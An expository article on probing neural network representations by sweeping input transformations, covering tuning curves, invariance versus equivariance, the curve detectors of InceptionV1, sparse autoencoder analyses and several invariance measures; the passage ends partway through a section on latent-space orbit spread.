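# Probing Neural Network Representations by Sweeping Input Transformations

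## Sweeping an input and recording the activations

In a transformation sweep, an experimenter changes one input to a trained neural network step by step, in a single known way, and records how the network's internal activity changes. For example, the experimenter might turn a photograph a few degrees at a time, move a lamp around a rendered object, or raise a number in a sentence from 1 to 100. Researchers run sweeps to learn which changes in the input show up inside a network, at what depth they fade, and whether the internal activity shifts in an orderly way as the input does.

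A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer below into a new list. A unit is one measured component of a layer, its activation is the number it holds for a given input, and the layer's representation of that input is the whole list, read as a vector. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a typical image network of the time, whose first layer slides 96 small filters across a colour picture 224 pixels square and produces 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Each grid is a channel, meaning one filter's response at every position, and experimenters often treat a whole channel as a single unit. The representation at that layer contains about 290,000 numbers, too many to plot directly. In a language model, a layer produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), but the procedure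 is otherwise the same.

Two units are enough to show most of what can happen. Take an edge with a dark side and a light side, and let θ be the direction in which the picture gets lighter. One unit has activation cos θ and the other sin θ. The Sobel filters, a classical pair of edge filters, behave roughly like this: one measures how fast brightness rises from left to right, the other how fast it rises from bottom to top. (Many real networks set negative activations to zero and would need four units for the same job. The toy version ignores this.)

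### The procedure

The experimenter chooses some inputs and a transformation with an adjustable amount. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues write the transformed input as τ(x, γ), where x is the original and γ is the amount, such as a number of degrees. They require that a larger γ make the input less like the original. Otherwise, the horizontal axis of the plot would not show how much the input had changed. The experimenter then varies γ in steps, feeds each version to the network and records the activations. Plotting an activation, or a similarity score between activations, against γ gives the response curve. For a single unit, this is a tuning curve, which usually peaks at some preferred value.

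Zeiler and Fergus plotted early curves of this kind for a deep network. They shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs, and at each step measured the Euclidean distance between the representations of the original and the altered copy. In layer 1, a small change produced a large distance. In layer 7, the effect was milder, and the distance grew almost linearly for shifts and scaling. The network's output was stable under shifts and scaling, but in general not under rotation, except for objects that look much the same when rotated. With only five photographs, the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but later studies used the same design with far more images.

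*What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) describes a stricter version. An object cut out of its photograph moves across a white background one pixel at a time, through every possible position. The object's pixels never change, so any change in the representation comes from position alone. The study compares the representation at every position with those at five anchor positions, the four corners and the centre. It scores each pair by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. A network fully invariant to shifts would score 1 for every pair.

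A curve also needs a baseline showing how similar unrelated inputs are. Suppose a photograph and its rotated copy have a similarity of 0.9 in some layer. That means little if two unrelated photographs score 0.88 there, which can happen when all the layer's representations share a large common component. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gets its baseline by shuffling the pairs, so that each original is compared with the transformed copy of another input. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) checks both ends of its scale, and its scores are near 1 with no transformation and near 0 with random activations. Goodfellow and colleagues build the baseline into a firing-rate score for each unit, using its responses to random inputs.

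### One edge, several curves

For the two edge units, a sweep with stops at 0°, 30° and 90° gives these numbers:

| Angle θ | Unit 1 (cos θ) | Unit 2 (sin θ) | Sum of the units | Distance from the pair at 0° | Length of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Each individual unit is tuned, with unit 1 peaking at 0° and unit 2 at 90°. The length of the pair, √(cos²θ + sin²θ), is invariant because it is 1 at every angle. The distance from the starting pair rises steadily to 2 at 180°. From the same activations, an experimenter will therefore report that the layer is very sensitive to orientation if they plot distance, or invariant to it if they plot length. A claim that a layer is "invariant" or "tuned" is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity was plotted.

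The column of sums shows that a sweep with large steps can miss changes. The sum is 37 per cent higher at 30° than at 0° or 90°, but it would look constant if the sweep stopped only at 0° and 90°.

There is a third way to read the table. Turn the edge by an angle α, and the pair changes by a fixed recipe:

- new unit 1 = cos α × (old unit 1) − sin α × (old unit 2)
- new unit 2 = sin α × (old unit 1) + cos α × (old unit 2)

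This recipe is multiplication by a rotation matrix, R(α). For example, if the edge starts at 30° and turns by 60°, the recipe gives 0.5 × 0.87 − 0.87 × 0.5 = 0 for the first unit and 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for the second (up to rounding), which matches the row for 90°. The matrix depends only on how far the edge turned, not on where it started. A representation that changes in this way is called equivariant.

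### Orbits, groups and the hidden action

The general definitions come from the mathematics of symmetry. Let gx be the input x after a transformation g, and let f(x) be the representation of x. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) defines the orbit of x as the set of everything the available transformations can produce from x. A sweep samples points along an orbit. For the edge, the orbit is the same edge at all angles, and f maps this orbit to a circle of radius 1 in the space of the two activations.

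Invariance means f(gx) = f(x) for every g and x, so f has the same value everywhere on an orbit, as the length of the pair does. Equivariance means f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g), the hidden action, is the rule by which the activations change when g acts on the input. In the example, ρ(g) is R(α). Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) is the identity for every g.

The definitions usually assume that the transformations form a group. A group is a set with a way of combining two members into a third that satisfies four conditions. *Symmetry-driven graph neural networks* (2021) lists these as closure, associativity, identity and inverse. Rotations of the plane meet all four. A turn of 30° followed by one of 60° is a turn of 90°. When combining three successive turns, either adjacent pair can be combined first. A turn of 0° does nothing, and a turn of −30° undoes one of 30°. The hidden action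 must preserve this structure. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) states this requirement for actions written as matrices. For example, R(60°) times R(30°) must equal R(90°), which is true of rotation matrices.

Paraphrasing a sentence means finding another with about the same meaning. No fixed paraphrasing operation can be applied to both "The shop shuts at six" and "She resigned", so there are no operations to combine or undo, and paraphrases do not form a group. A long chain of small rewordings can also drift far from the original meaning. One can still test invariance by comparing the representations of different wordings, but equivariance in the strict sense is undefined because there is no g for ρ(g) to depend on.

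Digital images have a milder version of the same problem. Rotating an image by 30° requires interpolating between pixels, so rotating it back does not quite restore the original. Schlesinger and colleagues concentrate on the four quarter turns in their image work because these move every pixel of a square image exactly onto a pixel position, which preserves all the information.

In a real network the hidden action is usually unknown, and a guess may be wrong. The action is easy to guess when the image is shifted, because the grids of activations in a convolutional layer shift too, ignoring complications such as pooling. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe another form, in which rotating the image amounts to reordering the units of a family, such as ten curve detectors that each respond to a different orientation. *Inability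 of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) gives an example of a wrong guess, using a network with one channel for the letter W and one for M. When a picture of a W is turned upside down, the M channel responds. Rotating the W channel's grid cannot reproduce this, because the hidden action also has to swap the channels.

The literal definition of equivariance is also very easy to satisfy. Raw pixels are equivariant to quarter turns, with the turn itself as the action. Any layer that keeps all inputs distinct is also equivariant, since ρ(g) can be defined as recovering the input from its activations, transforming it, and running the network again. Equivariance is informative when ρ(g) is simple. Lin and colleagues, for instance, require a single matrix M with f(T(x)) ≈ Mf(x), where T is the transformation. Even then, the score for raw pixels is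 a sensible baseline.

### From the cat's cortex to artificial networks

The method is older than deep learning. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and the cells did not respond to the circular spots they showed. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how, after hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into their optical instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". They found that such cells respond to lines and edges. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) rotated a narrow slit of light in steps over the part of the retina that drove a given cell. One cell fired strongly for a vertical slit and not at all for a horizontal one. They explained that the cell had a tall, narrow excitatory strip with inhibitory regions on either side, so a vertical slit filled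 the strip, while a horizontal one covered only a little of the strip and more of the area around it.

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel report that turning the stimulus more than 5 to 10° from the best angle usually reduced a simple cell's response greatly or abolished it. They also describe "complex" cells, whose responses depended on orientation but much less on position. One of these responded to a horizontal slit anywhere within a field 3° across. Whether this cell appears insensitive to position depends on the quantity plotted, because it fired when the light went off in the upper half of the field and when the light came on in the lower half.

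Machine learning researchers adopted the stimuli along with the method. Goodfellow and colleagues used gratings, a common reference stimulus made of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. For each unit, they found a grating that activated it strongly, then varied either the phase, which slides the stripes sideways, in steps of 9° or the orientation in steps of 4.5°, holding the other parameters fixed. Neuroscientists still use gratings too. *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* concerns how mouse neurons respond to finely spaced gratings. The standard smooth tuning models fail to reproduce these responses.

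Neuroscientists have now started to look for equivariance in brains as well. Beshkov and Einevoll found that rotating a stimulus traces out circles in the activity of the primary visual cortex, as it does with a cosine and sine pair, according to *Relationships between the degrees of freedom in the affine Gaussian derivative model*. *Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations* reports recordings from four visual areas in mice, where the responses to rotated images were both tuned and invariant, and grew more invariant in the higher areas. Common convolutional networks showed a similar trend towards invariance across their layers but were not equivariant to rotation. The dataset that Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) released from this work contains 2,760 images of 92 objects, each at 15 orientations and in 2 views.

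In monkeys, however, *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) found only weak evidence of equivariance in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, using 3D objects seen from many viewpoints. The best subspace it found there was no more equivariant than the image pixels. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, since rotating a flat image is a much simpler transformation than rotating a solid object, which hides some surfaces and reveals others.

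### Where the swept stimuli come from

Vision experiments use three main sources of images. Warped photographs have realistic content and an exactly known amount of change, but the warping leaves blank borders and interpolation blur. Synthetic drawings and renderings give the experimenter control over every parameter, though they look unlike the images the network was trained on. Natural video contains changes that are hard to reproduce artificially, such as an object turning in depth, but the experimenter knows the amount of change only roughly, and other things change at the same time.

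Some of these problems are avoidable. *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) avoids blank borders by warping 96×96-pixel images and keeping only the central 64×64 pixels. For its matching tests, the paper used an existing set of real photographs taken from different viewpoints or with different camera settings. Each transformation in that set was tied to particular pictures, so a drop in performance could be due to either the transformation or the content. To separate the two, the paper added a synthetic set made by applying six kinds of transformation at graded strengths to the same 16 base images, which gave 384 pairs.

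Goodfellow and colleagues compared tests on video with tests on gratings. In the video test, the amount of transformation is the time between frames. They compared an image patch with the patch at the same place up to five frames earlier or later, at sixty frames a second. Across 378 small networks, videos of sideways motion gave scores similar to those from sliding a grating. They could not find as close a match for rotation. They had made the rotation videos by turning a camera by hand, which adds small movements of other kinds.

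## Tuning curves of single units

The tuning curve of a single unit is the simplest response curve to interpret. Its preferred value is the value of the input property that produces the largest response, and its width is how far the property can move from that value before the response drops by, say, half. Some curves also have secondary peaks at other values. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) gives the usual interpretation in neuroscience, which is that a peak means the neuron is selective for the property and a flat curve means its firing carries no information about the property.

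Studies of hundreds of units need a rule for what counts as a peak. *TAVAE* (2026), which models the visual cortex with an artificial network, bases its rule on curve fitting. For each of 1,799 units, the study averages the responses to gratings over phase and fits the resulting orientation curve twice, once with a single smooth bump and once with a constant. A unit counts as orientation selective if the bump's R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) exceeds the constant's by at least 0.5, and 1,415 units pass. The best constant explains none of the variation, so a unit passes if the bump explains at least half of it. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the response, so a unit whose activation barely changes can pass if it changes smoothly. A unit with two sharp peaks can fail because a single bump may fit its curve poorly.

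*Beyond topography* (2025) uses a method better suited to tuning curves with several peaks. It showed small image networks a wedge at 36 positions around a circle and split each unit's 36 responses into harmonics, which are waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles per turn. A unit with a dominant one-cycle wave has a single preferred direction. If the two-cycle wave dominates, the responses repeat every 180°, as they would for a unit that responds to a line's tilt regardless of which end is up.

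A tuning curve also depends on the properties the experimenter holds fixed. *IRIS* (2026) probes vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, with gratings at 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths. Varying phase and stripe width as well as orientation raises the number of images from 36 to 720, but this is reasonable because a unit that looks untuned at one stripe width may have a sharp peak at another.

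### Ten curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a family of units in its fifth layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at a different orientation. The network develops these units although it is trained only to classify images.

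The group noticed that people who argue about whether a unit "detects curves" are often arguing about different things, and separated four claims:

- Causality: the unit responds to the curve itself, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: it responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second function.
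- Family: together, the units cover all orientations.

Sweeps test the family claim directly by rotating a curve through 360° and checking that at least one unit responds at each orientation. They can support generality within the range tested. Sweeps of drawn curves also help establish causality, because nothing else in the picture changes, though the group relied more on feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. For these units, the result was always a curve. A sweep cannot establish purity, because the unit might also respond to something that was not varied.

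### Rotated photographs and drawn arcs

For the joint tuning curves, the group took photographs that strongly activated one unit in the family, rotated them, and plotted the activations of the whole family together. Each unit's curve was a bell-like bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation fell, the next one's rose. The chosen unit's peak is weak evidence, since the group selected photographs that activated that unit. The other units' peaks are better evidence because they appear in order of orientation, at rotations that nobody selected for.

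Photographs don't come with labels for orientation or radius, so the group next drew its own curves and varied both. The results are heatmaps, with orientation along one axis and curvature along the other. Plain drawings turned out to be extraordinarily effective, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. (In unit 379, which the group studied most closely, positive activations tail off exponentially and not like a bell curve, so such a value is less freakish than it sounds.)

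The bright region in these heatmaps is roughly a triangle, because a unit responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. The group explains that a tightly curved arc contains many curve orientations, while a full circle contains all of them and a straight line contains none. The unit's tuning width for orientation therefore depends on the curvature at which one measures it.

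At the straight end, the units still respond partially to edges in a narrow band of orientations. To test whether they detect any shape with the right orientation, the group swept angles, meaning two straight arms that meet at a corner. The heatmap showed two lines, one for each arm lining up with the tangent of the preferred curve. Activation was highest where the lines touched, because there the angle most resembled the curve. The group then rounded off the corner in stages. As the shape became rounder, peak activation rose steadily and the space between the two lines filled in to form the triangle. An orientation detector insensitive to curvature would not show that rise. This is probably the most informative of the sweeps, because it varies curvature, the property the units are named after.

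The group also varied whether the shapes were filled and whether they had colour, and the units still responded, consistent with the claim of generality. Olah and colleagues note, however, that the units respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, so they are not fully invariant to colour. They also note a somewhat stronger response when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve.

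To assess purity, one of the researchers hand-labelled more than 800 images from the dataset, sampled from across the activation range of unit 379. Images that activated the unit strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve, but strong responses are rare. The unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and then mostly weakly. When images are weighted by the activation they produce, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. They may be right, since many images labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves when they examined what was driving the unit. Still, 55 per cent is much lower than one would expect from the heatmaps alone.

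### Echoes, streaks, gaps and cups

A radial tuning curve wraps the orientation axis around a circle, so a single peak looks like a petal. The group used these plots to compare curve units in four successive layers. Units in conv2d2, two layers below 3b, respond to one range of orientations and, weakly, to the range 180° away. These secondary peaks, which the group called "echoes", are still present in 3a but not in 3b.

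The weights between early and later curve detectors suggest how the echoes disappear. Olah and colleagues examined these weights for four orientations 90° apart. Each later unit receives positive weights from early units of the same orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. When an early unit echoes, the early unit that properly responds to that curve would therefore inhibit the later unit that the echo excites.

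The heatmaps also contain thin streaks, where a barely perceptible difference in orientation or curvature changes the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same fragility as early as the edge filters in the network's second layer. A sweep with coarse steps can land on a streak or just beside it, and the plotted curve may look smooth either way. These heatmaps vary only two properties, and the researchers suspected that the full space of pixel changes contains worse cases.

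The radial plot for 3b also has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, at orientations where none of the ten units responds much. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Taken strictly, though, the family claim is false for the ten units alone.

Unit 4a:406, one layer further up, shows a different kind of failure. Its tuning curve suggests a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling secondary responses at two other angles. But the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and the group concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The first description is partly right, since the rim of a cup does contain an upward-facing curve, but the stimuli were all flat arcs, so the sweep could describe the unit only in those terms.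 A sweep of viewpoint might also have led to the better description, but looking at the photographs took less work.

### Families of copies

The curve detectors are an example of what Olah and colleagues call naturally occurring equivariance: a trained network often contains many transformed copies of one feature without being designed to. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers. Lines look the same after half a turn, so families of line detectors repeat after 180°, and some detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90°. Other families vary in hue, with one colour at the centre and the opposite colour around it. In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs become more common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. Copies at different scales also occur, usually in different layers.

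Sweeps of two different transformations can include some of the same stimuli. For example, a colour contrast unit responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps them, which has the same effect as rotating the image by 180°. An experimenter who treats hue and rotation as independent will therefore count some stimuli twice.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the two-parameter method to another family of units, which respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other. This pattern is a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. The study varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio between the two levels of detail. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle.

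Rotating the image would reorder the ten units exactly only if they were perfect copies at equal spacing. The gaps in 3b rule that out, and Olah and colleagues accept that families can have holes and that one copy may be wired slightly differently from the rest. As a check, they trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors of InceptionV1. This is decent evidence that the families are not just a pattern imposed by people sorting pictures, although calling two features counterparts is itself a judgement.

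### A circuit built by hand

A tuning curve describes how a unit responds, but not how the network produces that response. The group tried to explain the mechanism by reading the curve-detection algorithm off the weights and then rebuilding it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small network with weights set by hand, which the researchers tested on the same sweep of drawn curves as the original network. The hand-built units responded approximately as the original ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

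This is stronger evidence than another tuning curve would be, because the hand-set weights are a hypothesis that could have failed. However, the agreement covers only the inputs in the sweep, and two circuits that match on drawn arcs can still differ on photographs of fur. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in the real circuit whose role they do not understand, and a rebuild based on the parts they do understand presumably omits them.

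*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) studied a unit in AlexNet, an older image classifier, that appears to detect concentric circles. The study measured the unit's response to arcs of varying size and rotation, then pruned the connections that mattered least for its response to chosen images. One of the remaining subcircuits preserved the response across sizes but only for certain rotations, and another did the same for different rotations. A response that looks like that of a single circle detector can thus come from separable parts, which the unit's response surface alone would not reveal.

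### Ten units out of 480

Layer 3b has 480 units, and the curve detectors are about 2 per cent of them. The group chose them because they already looked like curve detectors. So the study establishes that such units exist, and says little about the typical unit. (How to select units fairly is a problem for every kind of sweep.)

Single units may also be the wrong thing to measure. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Rotating a cat's face might well produce a clean tuning curve for this unit, but the curve wouldn't show that the unit also responds to cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. A feature is then a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of units, and any single unit mixes several features.

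Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, can be used to look for such directions. In this formula, b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction for a given input. A penalty during training keeps most strengths at zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers and ran the learned features through the same sweep of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding at orientations where no unit did.

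At least one double curve unit, unit 359, also split, mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger sparsity penalty. The leftover shrank as the penalty rose, and the two single-curve features grew. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic count. It covers only the branch of layer 3b with the largest filters, where curve detectors are concentrated. When Gorton trained on all the branches together, no feature lay entirely within that one, and the most specialised had about 80 per cent of its positive weights there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over more than one layer. A sweep of any one layer would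 capture only part of such a feature.

A later method includes the sweep in training. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, ran InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each image, made up of 16 rotations and their mirror images. A crosscoder then learned to predict the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original image alone. Each learned feature has 32 blocks, one per version, and comparing the blocks reveals the feature's symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after 180°. The features formed clusters that largely agreed with the families people had sorted by hand, and these clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. This partly answers the complaint about hand-picking, since nobody had to choose the curve detectors first.

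### One curve or many detectors?

An autoencoder with more directions might fill the gaps by cutting the range of orientations into thinner slices, in which case the number of curve detectors it finds would reflect its own size. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show this on a toy problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. (A manifold here is a continuous curve or surface of activations, like the circle that the two edge units trace.) Given points on a circle, autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 directions spread their directions around it. Each direction covered a narrower arc as the number of directions grew, and the loss kept falling slightly.

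Michaud and colleagues left open whether this happens in real networks. In layer 3b, with 7,680 directions, they found that a meaningful fraction of directions had a near-duplicate, which could be a sign of slicing or just of redundant copies that training does little to discourage. They also found evidence against slicing. When the toy data varied in strength as well as in angle, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, or four for a circle. By contrast, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that in practice autoencoders often break a manifold into fragments that behave like localised detectors, even when they reconstruct the activations well.

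Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) revisited the curve detectors in *Structuring Sparsity*. They report that the autoencoder features fill most of the gaps but still split a single object into pieces. Their alternative learns blocks of directions that switch on and off together. One block of 16 dimensions stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop, with 59 per cent of its variance in the first harmonic (one cycle per turn), 18 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. To check that the higher harmonics were not an artefact, they replaced everything beyond the first harmonic with random noise of equal size. The second and third harmonics then fell to about 0.04 per cent each.

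That rules out noise, but it doesn't decide between one loop and a row of separate detectors. Suppose each unit's tuning curve is the upper half of a cosine wave, and the units differ only in their preferred orientation. Together they trace a loop with about 84 per cent of its variance in the first harmonic and 15 per cent in the second. Narrower curves put more of the variance in higher harmonics. So the harmonics that Fel and colleagues report are roughly what a family of narrow tuning curves should produce, and "ten detectors" and "one loop" are to some extent two descriptions of the same activations. The argument for the loop is that it is a more compact description. On DINOv3, a more recent vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did.

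Even if no single unit responds strongly at an orientation between two tuning curves, weak activations across many units can still determine the angle. The block's response at every orientation indicates that this happens in layer 3b, where the layer as a whole represents curves at all orientations despite the gaps between the ten hand-picked units.

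## Invariance, and how to tell it from insensitivity

Suppose a unit's activation stays at 0.7 while a photograph of a dog rotates through a full circle. The unit may detect dogs at any angle, or it may output 0.7 for every image. A unit with constant output satisfies f(gx) = f(x) exactly, so it is perfectly invariant to rotation, but it represents nothing. Both kinds of unit produce the same response curve, so the experimenter has to test other photographs to tell them apart.

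Measures of invariance therefore compare how much an activation changes along an orbit with how much it changes between unrelated inputs. If the two changes are equally small, the flat curve is a sign of insensitivity.

This comparison doesn't catch every misleading curve, because a curve is also flat when the input hardly changes. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, rotated photographs and recorded the outputs of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet. Rotation usually reduced the networks' confidence in the right answer sharply. For an orange, however, confidence stayed constant, since an orange looks nearly the same upside down, and for objects with mirror symmetry it recovered at 180°. Comparing the pixels before and after rotation will expose this problem, but a baseline of unrelated photographs won't, because the networks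 do react to those. One can also avoid symmetrical objects. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) tested three vision models on 360 rotations of a handwritten Japanese character, chosen over a numeral 0 because the symmetries of the 0 would have interfered more with the result.

### A firing-rate score

Goodfellow and colleagues built the comparison into a score for single units. They treat a unit as a detector that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, and calculate the score in four steps:

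1. Show the unit random inputs and set its threshold so that it fires on 1 per cent of them. This share is the global firing rate, G.
2. Find inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible.
3. Transform each of these inputs by limited amounts and record the share of the transformed versions on which the unit still fires. The average share is the local firing rate, L.
4. Divide one by the other: S = L/G.

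When G is 0.01, a unit that fires on 40 per cent of the transformed inputs scores 0.40/0.01 = 40, and the highest possible score is 100. A unit whose output is always 0.7 can't have a G of 0.01, because any threshold makes it fire either always or never. The procedure accepts a threshold with a higher G for such units, so this one fires on every input, L and G are both 1, and the score is 1. A unit that fires on a random 1 per cent of inputs, regardless of their content, also scores 1 (0.01/0.01).

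The threshold discards information about how strongly a unit responds. Suppose a unit counts as firing when its activation is above 0.8, and its activation falls from 3 to 0.9 over the sweep. It scores 100, although its tuning curve has an obvious peak. The score also depends on the range of the sweep, since a unit that stays above the threshold through a 5° rotation may fall below it during a 50° rotation.

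Goodfellow and colleagues score a network by averaging the scores of the best-scoring units in its deepest layer, for example the top 20 per cent. They leave out the other units because a good representation might use some units for an object's identity and others for its position, and an average over all units would penalise the network for the position units. Leaving them out is reasonable, but Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that nothing determines the right proportion of units to include and that it may differ between transformations.

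The 2009 results come from networks that are tiny by today's standards. Most were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and these were trained on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. On the video test, a single-layer autoencoder without regularisation scored 25.88, averaged over all units. The best one scored 32.41 on the same measure, using a penalty that keeps most units inactive and another that keeps the weights small. High-scoring networks had learned edge detectors, and networks whose units had all learned much the same function scored very low.

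Adding layers helped the autoencoders only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues took the best network at each depth from one to three layers and retrained it 100 times from different random weights. The score rose with depth (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), but the averages at all three depths were between 16.5 and 21. The deeper networks were slightly less invariant to shifts and more invariant to rotation.

Depth made a much larger difference in a convolutional deep belief network. After each convolution, this type of network pools, merging the responses from each block of two by two neighbouring positions into one. Its scores were:

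| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding a grating | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Turning a grating | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video of sideways motion | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video of an object turning in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The increases range from roughly 40 to 80 per cent, with the largest for turning in depth. Those in the first and third rows are expected, because pooling builds in some tolerance to small shifts. Window size may also explain part of the increase. A pooled unit in layer 1 receives input from 11 by 11 pixels and one in layer 2 from 31 by 31, so a small movement displaces a smaller share of the larger window. Goodfellow and colleagues decline to compare the belief network with the autoencoders because the two models' windows differ in size, and the same caution should apply to the two layers in the table.

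### Ratios of variances

Quiroga and colleagues make the same comparison without a threshold. For each unit, they arrange the activations in a grid with one row per input and one column per transformation. The transformation variance is the variance within each row, averaged over rows, and measures how much the activation changes when only the transformation changes. The sample variance is the variance within each column, averaged over columns, and measures how much the activation changes from one input to another. The normalised variance is the transformation variance divided by the sample variance. It is 0 when the unit is exactly invariant, and 1 when transforming an input changes the activation as much as replacing it with another input.

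Four invented units, each with two images in two positions, show how the ratio behaves:

| Unit | Image 1 upright, rotated | Image 2 upright, rotated | Transformation variance | Sample variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12 | 2, 4 | 2 | 32 | 0.06 |
| B | 10, 2 | 12, 4 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| C | 0.010, 0.012 | 0.002, 0.004 | 0.000002 | 0.000032 | 0.06 |
| D | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

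Unit A's output depends mostly on which image it receives, and unit B's mostly on whether the image is upright. Unit C is unit A scaled down a thousandfold. Its curve would look flat on the same axes, but it gets the same score as A. I think that is right in principle, because the next layer can undo the scaling with larger weights. Unit D is the stuck unit. Quiroga and colleagues set its ratio to 1 "as a compromise", which at least stops it from counting as invariant.

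The ratio can also become infinite. In datasets with black borders, a unit at the edge of the picture never varies from one original image to the next, so its sample variance is zero. Shifting the image can move part of a digit to that edge, which makes the unit vary across transformations, and the ratio then divides by zero. For convolutional channels, Quiroga and colleagues therefore average both variances over all positions before dividing.

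They also tried analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several groups have the same mean, with each transformation as a group. It classed almost every unit as not invariant. With large samples, even a trivial difference in means is statistically significant, so a test for exact invariance isn't much use on real networks. The test can also pass a unit that isn't invariant. If rotation raises a unit's activation for half the images and lowers it equally for the rest, the group means are equal.

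To validate the ratio, the group trained small convolutional classifiers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, applying increasingly strong random rotations, scalings or shifts to the training images. Networks trained this way mostly keep their accuracy on transformed images, so a valid measure should show more invariance in them. The normalised variance did, mainly in the fully connected layers near the output, but the firing-rate score often showed less.

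This result may not count against the original firing-rate score, because the comparison uses a different version. Quiroga and colleagues estimated the thresholds from a normal distribution to save memory. Their formula for the local rate also averages over the whole dataset, whereas the original uses only inputs that strongly activate the unit. Without that restriction, L is the firing rate on transformed images. In a network trained on transformed images, L and G should be about equal, so the score will be close to 1 whether or not the unit is selective.

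Thirty networks trained from different random weights had nearly the same profile of invariance across their layers. But the profile changed with the dataset and the transformation, so a network's invariance to rotation on digits is poor evidence about its invariance on photographs.

Scores for single units can miss invariance in combinations of units, such as the constant length of the cosine and sine pair. Whole-layer measures start from the full activation vector. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), for example, uses the scaled variance of a network's outputs around their average over the orbit.

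### The spread of an orbit

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, apply the same idea to the latent space, the space of activations just before the final classifier. They take all rotated versions of an image, average their representations to find the centre of the orbit, and measure how far the versions lie from it:

latent deviation = (average distance from the orbit's centre) / (average distance between different inputs)

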